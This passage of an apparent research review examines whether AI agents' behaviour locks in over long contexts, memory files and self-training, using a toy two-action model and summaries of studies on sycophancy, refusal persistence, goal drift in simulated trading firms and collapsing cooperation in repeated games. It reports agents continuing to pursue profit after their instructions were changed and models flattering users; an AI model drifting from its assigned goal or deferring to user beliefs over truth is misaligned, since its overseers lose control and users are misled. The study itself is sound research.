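The last change is the hardest to make, because deleting a failed action normally deletes its result as well. The comparison suggested for text loops would work here too. One record would contain twenty identical failed searches, and the other would contain a single search and a note that it had failed twenty times. A third record, containing twenty different failed searches, would show whether the agent was reacting to the repeated action or only to a long record of failure.

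## Whether behaviour can lock in over long runs, memory and further training

A stuck agent's loop usually ends with the run. Lock-in would last longer. A pattern of behaviour locks in if it persists because of its own repetition, after the reasons for it are gone. Something has to carry the repetition forward, and a language model offers three places for it:

| Where the pattern sits | What lock-in requires | What would remove it |
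|---|---|---|
| One long context | The earlier actions stay in view and outweigh present reasons | A fresh context |
| Notes or memory that later runs read | Later runs act on the record, then keep it or write it again | Deleting or correcting the record |
| Weights (the model's parameters), updated on its own outputs | Training makes frequent behaviour more frequent, and too little pushes back | Different training |

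### A model of two actions

The following model is invented, but it shows how strong the pull of repetition has to be. Suppose an agent keeps choosing between an old action and a new one. Let p be the old action's share of the record. Let b be its present advantage in value, which is negative when the new action is better, and let k be the pull of past frequency. The agent chooses the old action next with probability

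sigmoid(b + k(2p − 1)), where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The term 2p − 1 is zero for an evenly mixed record and 1 for a record that holds only the old action. The record settles when the probability of choosing the old action equals its share so far:

p = sigmoid(b + k(2p − 1)).

A settled point is stable if the slope of the right-hand side there, 2k · p(1 − p), is below 1, because a small disturbance then shrinks. Since p(1 − p) is never more than ¼, the slope can't exceed k/2. If k is 2 or less, there is only one settled point, and the agent ends up there whatever it did before. There can be two stable states only if k is above 2, which means the record must strongly affect the next choice. Even at k = 2, going from an evenly split record to one that holds only the old action multiplies the odds of choosing that action by about 7.

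With b at −0.5, so that the old action is somewhat worse, its share settles as follows:

| k | Settled share of the old action |
|---|---|
| 0 (no effect of history) | 38% |
| 1 | 28% |
| 3 | 4% |
| 4 | 96% or 1% |
| 6 | 99.6% or 0.2% |

A moderate pull towards past choices helps the better action, because the agent already chooses it more often. With a stronger pull (k = 4), the outcome depends on the agent's history. If the old action makes up more than about 63% of the record, the agent drifts towards choosing it 96% of the time, compared with 38% without any history.

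The upper state disappears when its slope reaches 1. At k = 4 this happens at p ≈ 0.854, where b = ln(p/(1 − p)) − 4(2p − 1) ≈ −1.07. The agent therefore keeps choosing the worse action most of the time until its disadvantage has roughly doubled from b = −0.5. Once the agent has switched, moving b back to −0.5 doesn't restore the old action, because the record now makes the new one more likely.

Lock-in is very durable in this model because the model assumes that the agent sees a long record of its actions. Lock-in is fragile when the record is short. If the agent sees only its last five actions, two chance departures lower the old action's share to 60%, which is below the tipping point. None of the studies below measured k, but some found outcomes that look like two stable states.

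### Refusals, errors and flattery across turns

In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) measured whether a model's behaviour carries over from one turn of a conversation to the next. They looked at hallucination (here, any wrong answer to a factual question), refusal, and sycophancy, in which the model goes along with what the user seems to believe. They ran three open models with 8 to 20 billion parameters through 100 conversations on each of six datasets. Each conversation had 20 turns, with questions on similar topics.

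They treated a conversation as a chain with two states, behaviour present (+) and behaviour absent (−), and added up the probabilities of staying in each:

T = P(+ | +) + P(− | −).

T is 1 if the previous turn makes no difference. T − 1 equals P(+ | +) − P(+ | −), the probability of the behaviour after a turn that showed it minus its probability after one that didn't. On average T was 1.31, a gap of 31 percentage points.

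Similar questions make this hard to interpret. A model that refuses one request for help with a crime will probably refuse the next one too, even if it has no memory of the first. Simhi and colleagues therefore also shuffled the questions, and in a further test on Llama-3.1-8B they compared answers to the same question after different preceding turns. The gaps, in percentage points, come from adding their two probabilities:

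| Behaviour | Similar questions | Shuffled questions | Same question (Llama only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, Natural Questions | 13 | 0 | 3 |
| Hallucination, TriviaQA | 12 | 1 | 3 |
| Refusal, SORRY-Bench | 57 | 9 | 17 |
| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 59 | 4 | 5 |
| Sycophancy, user right but unsure | 33 | 12 | 20 |
| Sycophancy, user wrong but confident | 14 | 6 | 13 |

The last column is the best evidence that earlier behaviour matters, and most of its gaps are small. Much of the apparent persistence of refusals probably comes from the questions, although the first two columns average three models and so aren't strictly comparable with the last. The evidence for persistence is stronger for sycophancy. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, both since superseded, had gaps of 2 to 14 points for hallucination and −1 to 40 points for sycophancy on similar questions.

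Even the large gaps are far from lock-in. In a two-state chain, a turn's influence shrinks by the same factor with each further turn, so a gap of 57 points after one turn shrinks to about 6 points after five. Turns two and three steps back had some influence of their own, but much less than the latest turn.

Simhi and colleagues also describe a "geometric trap" in the model's internal vectors. They averaged these vectors separately for answers with and without a behaviour, then measured the angle between the two averages. Behaviours with a wider angle, above all refusal, tended to persist more (rank correlation 0.78). But when they shuffled the questions, the angles stayed about the same while the persistence mostly disappeared, so a wide angle is not enough on its own to make a behaviour persist.

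### Drifting from an assigned goal

A longer-lasting pattern would be more worrying if it displaced the agent's assigned goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested this in a simulated investment firm. They told agents to minimise the portfolio's carbon emissions, but to pursue profit for a while first as a means to that end. After up to 64 quarters of trading, the agent had to detect that the temporary phase was over and return to the original goal.

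They scored drift from 0 to 1 in two ways over the next ten quarters. Drift through action measured how much less of its budget the agent put into low-emission stocks than an agent that had not gone through the profit phase. Drift through inaction measured how many of the old profitable stocks it failed to sell.

Three of the four models drifted substantially, and they drifted more after longer profit phases. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly drifted even after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens, and it never drifted through action in 240 runs. All the models drifted more through inaction than through action, but drift through inaction is weaker evidence of repetition because an agent can keep old stocks by overlooking them.

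To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift fell sharply in nearly every case, so length alone can't explain it. They then restored the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with random strings, and drift increased with the number of these replies. An agent that copies meaningless replies can't trade, so the increase suggests that agents tend to imitate earlier turns. They call the evidence only suggestive, because most correlations between this test and the original drift were not statistically significant.

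*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the work with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agents had to maximise profit while receiving news items and emails that urged them to care about emissions. All the newer models stuck to the profit goal almost perfectly over 30 quarters.

The results changed when the newer models took over after GPT-4o mini had drifted for 30 quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and usually increased it. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly recognised the right goal but had trouble acting on it. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 recovered reliably. In a version with a 32-quarter temporary phase, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten quarters. Many of the others put new money into the right stocks but kept the wrong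 ones they had inherited.

Some of this may be misunderstanding. GPT-5-mini also failed to recover fully when the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the context) didn't explicitly say that the whole budget included stocks already held. Menon and colleagues also report that the effect of an inherited record depended heavily on the environment when they moved from trading to a simulated emergency room.

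Their closest test of lock-in used each model's own record. An agent pursued profit for 15 quarters, and then the researchers changed the goal in its system prompt to cutting emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the reasoning version of Sonnet 4.5 usually switched.

This fits the definition of lock-in well, but repetition wasn't the only thing sustaining the old pattern. After the switch, the emails and news encouraged the pursuit of profit, as the record did. Rewriting the prompt in place also made the agent appear to have ignored its instructions for 15 quarters, which a model could take as a sign that the instructions don't count. Runs with the same pressure and prompt but a neutral history would show how much the repeated trades contribute.

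### A stored record of past choices

A record of past choices can keep both players in a game stuck in a bad pattern. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model play four games in which each player gains by exploiting the others but all do better if they cooperate. They tested seven models in games of up to 500 rounds. In each round, the agents saw everyone's choices from between 0 and 80 previous rounds.

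In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation deteriorated as the visible record grew:

| Model and game | Cooperation with 2 rounds visible | With 80 rounds visible |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, Prisoner's Dilemma | 92.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Trust Game | 92.7% | 7.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Prisoner's Dilemma | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-3-12B, Trust Game | 51.2% | 9.5% |

In the Trust Game, two players who never cooperate earn 4 points each per round, compared with 10 each if they always cooperate. In round 256 of one game, Gemma reasoned that its partner always refused to cooperate and that it should therefore keep doing the same. The partner was another copy of Gemma, so each player's refusals gave the other a reason to continue.

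A longer record also makes the prompt longer, so Liu and colleagues tested whether content or length reduced cooperation. They kept 80 rounds visible in the Trust Game but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds in which both players had cooperated. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested, though it recovered less when they left in more real rounds. Since the length never changed, the content must have caused the difference.

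Some results also resemble the two stable states of the two-action model. In the Traveler's Dilemma game, GPT-OSS-120B cooperated 34% of the time when it could see 40 rounds, but with a standard deviation of 47 points over three runs. A spread that large suggests that the model cooperated almost throughout one run and hardly at all in the other two. The early rounds may have determined which pattern each run followed.

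None of this isolates the effect of an agent's own past actions, because the invented rounds changed the partner's choices too. An agent that refuses to cooperate may be responding sensibly to a partner who has refused 78 times, rather than repeating its own refusals out of habit. A better test would change only the agent's own choices. In games between an agent that saw 80 rounds and one that saw two, the agent with the longer record cooperated 10 to 28 percentage points less. This confirms that the record matters, but the record again includes both players' choices.

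These games also don't test the second route to lock-in, which is memory. The program kept a complete and accurate record of a single game, whereas an agent with a memory file writes its own notes and carries them into different tasks. A pattern survives in that file only if each new run reads the note, follows it and leaves it in place. If the probability of that is 0.95 per run, about half of such patterns are gone after 14 runs. They would last longer in a file that nobody prunes.

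A note can also replace repetition. After eighty failed attempts, an agent might write "this partner never cooperates". The next run would read that one statement instead of the eighty attempts, and the statement could keep the behaviour going even if the model had no tendency to copy repeated actions. The remedy would be to check whether the statement is still true.

### Training on a model's own behaviour

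If repetition entered the weights, clearing the context or the notes would no longer help. But training a model on its own outputs doesn't automatically favour the most frequent ones. If a model chooses an action 60% of the time and its developers train it on a fair sample of its choices, the expected share afterwards is still 60%.

The behaviour can still narrow in two ways. Rare actions can drop out by chance. An action with a probability of 1% has a 37% chance of not appearing in a sample of 100, and the model can't relearn it from data that doesn't contain it. The sampling can also favour common actions. Suppose the developers sample at a temperature of 0.5, which squares the odds, and the model learns the resulting distribution exactly. Without earning any reward, an action that starts at 60% then rises to 69%, 84%, 96% and 99.8% over four rounds of training.

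Both calculations leave out the selection that real training usually involves. Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own outputs, but it strengthens those that score well, so a bad habit should become less common. This correction can fail because a model only receives rewards for actions it tries.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, studied how training affects this willingness to try things. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on bandit games of 50 presses, then tested them on games of 300. Some agents learned from rewards. Others learned to follow UCB, a bonus rule like the one that Schmied and colleagues gave their largest model, either by imitating worked examples or by earning a reward whenever they made the same choice as the rule. These are the results for the larger model on games with five buttons:

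| Agent | Presses of the best button | Games in which it never returned to the best button after press 50 | After press 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Rewarded with the game's own payouts | 79.8% | 1.6% | 4.7% |
| Rewarded for the true average of the chosen button | 81.1% | 3.1% | 6.2% |
| Trained on worked UCB examples | 81.3% | 6.2% | 6.2% |
| Rewarded for matching UCB | 85.7% | 7.8% | 9.4% |
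| The UCB rule itself | 80.6% | 3.1% | 4.7% |
| Always pressing the best button so far | 71.7% | 25.0% | 25.0% |

Training made the agents better on average but more likely to abandon the best button permanently. In single games, they tended to press it either almost always or almost never, whereas the untrained model's results were mostly in the middle. The 9.4% figure represents only six of 64 test games. The contrast with zero before training is suggestive, but the trained agents differ from one another by only a few games.

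Chen and colleagues found a likely reason in the written reasoning of the agent that earned rewards for matching UCB. UCB scores a button by its average reward plus C · √(ln t / N), where t is the total number of presses so far and N is the number of presses of that button. The agent instead used C · √(ln(N + 1) / N). With C at 0.5, UCB gives a button pressed twice a bonus of 0.70 after 50 total presses and 0.84 after 300, while the agent's version stays at 0.37. If two unlucky presses leave the best button's average 0.5 below the leader's, UCB will press it again, but the agent never will.

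This is premature confidence in early rewards, so it is more like a cached value than a value-free habit. The agents saw only the number of presses and the average reward for each button, not a list of their past actions. The weights also stayed fixed during the test games. Training had produced an agent that settles early in any game, rather than one with a particular action fixed in its weights. Training can also have the opposite effect, since reinforcement learning halved the small Gemma model's frequency bias.

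### The case against lock-in

Most contexts are short-lived, and clearing them leaves nothing behind in the weights. Clearing the context therefore almost entirely prevents lock-in by the first route, provided the program doesn't copy the pattern into a summary. But losing the history can also hurt performance. In Liu and colleagues' games, agents that could see no past rounds rarely cooperated in the Trust Game, and most models did best with a short record.

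Feedback can also correct a pattern. In the two-action model, bad results lower b until the upper state disappears, and the reminders in Serval's counting experiment had a similar effect. But feedback can only correct an agent if it reaches the agent. An agent that has stopped pressing the best button gets no further evidence about it, and two players who have both stopped cooperating see only results that confirm their choice.

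The evidence on reasoning is mixed. It helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 adopt its new goal and kept Qwen3 models from repeating their own errors in the running-total task, but it often made things worse in the cooperation games. With 80 rounds visible in the Trust Game, Llama-3.3-70B always cooperated when it answered directly, but only 6.9% of the time when it first wrote out its reasoning. Liu and colleagues chose this example because it was the largest effect for that model, and some models also stopped cooperating when they answered directly. Still, the written reasoning often listed the partner's past refusals, which may make another refusal easier to justify.

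One possible explanation is that the context in the trading and adding tasks included the right goal or rule, so an agent that reasoned about it could return to the right behaviour. In the games, the agent had to work out what to do from the record of past play. If so, reasoning would help an agent break from its past behaviour only when it has other information to reason from.

Further training can also undo locked-in behaviour. Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about future benefits from one of the games. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rate in the Trust Game, which it hadn't been trained on, rose from 34.8% to 100%. However, 98% of the training examples ended in cooperation, so the model may have partly learned to cooperate regardless of its reasoning.

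### Repetition or a learned goal

An agent may also persist in a behaviour because it has adopted a new goal. Arike and colleagues were interested in "intrinsification", in which a system adopts a means, such as making money, as a permanent end. An agent that keeps buying profitable stocks after the profit phase ends could be repeating its earlier actions or pursuing profit for its own sake.

The trading results suggest something broader than repeated actions. In the test by Menon and colleagues, the stocks on offer changed from quarter to quarter, so the agents that stuck with profit couldn't just buy the same ones again and had to work out which of the new stocks were profitable. At the end of the runs by Arike and colleagues, GPT-4o mini usually named a goal that conflicted with its instructions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. But a model can also name a goal by describing what it reads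 in its own record, so these answers aren't conclusive.

Agents may have held some goals before the run began. When Arike and colleagues gave agents a weakly worded profit goal and pressed them to care about emissions, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. When they swapped the two goals, the scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. This difference may reflect how persuasive the messages were, but the models may also have preferred low emissions from the start. Appeals to being helpful, harmless or honest, which developers train models to be, influenced the agents more than blunt demands did.

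Two tests would help distinguish these explanations. The first is to move the agent into a fresh context with neutral instructions. If the behaviour disappears, it depended on the record, either because the agent was repeating an action or because it had inferred a goal from the record. If the behaviour remains, it comes from the weights, and the earlier run didn't create it. The second is to change which action serves the supposed goal, for instance by making the stocks the agent has always bought unprofitable. An agent pursuing profit would then sell them, while one repeating its past actions would keep buying.
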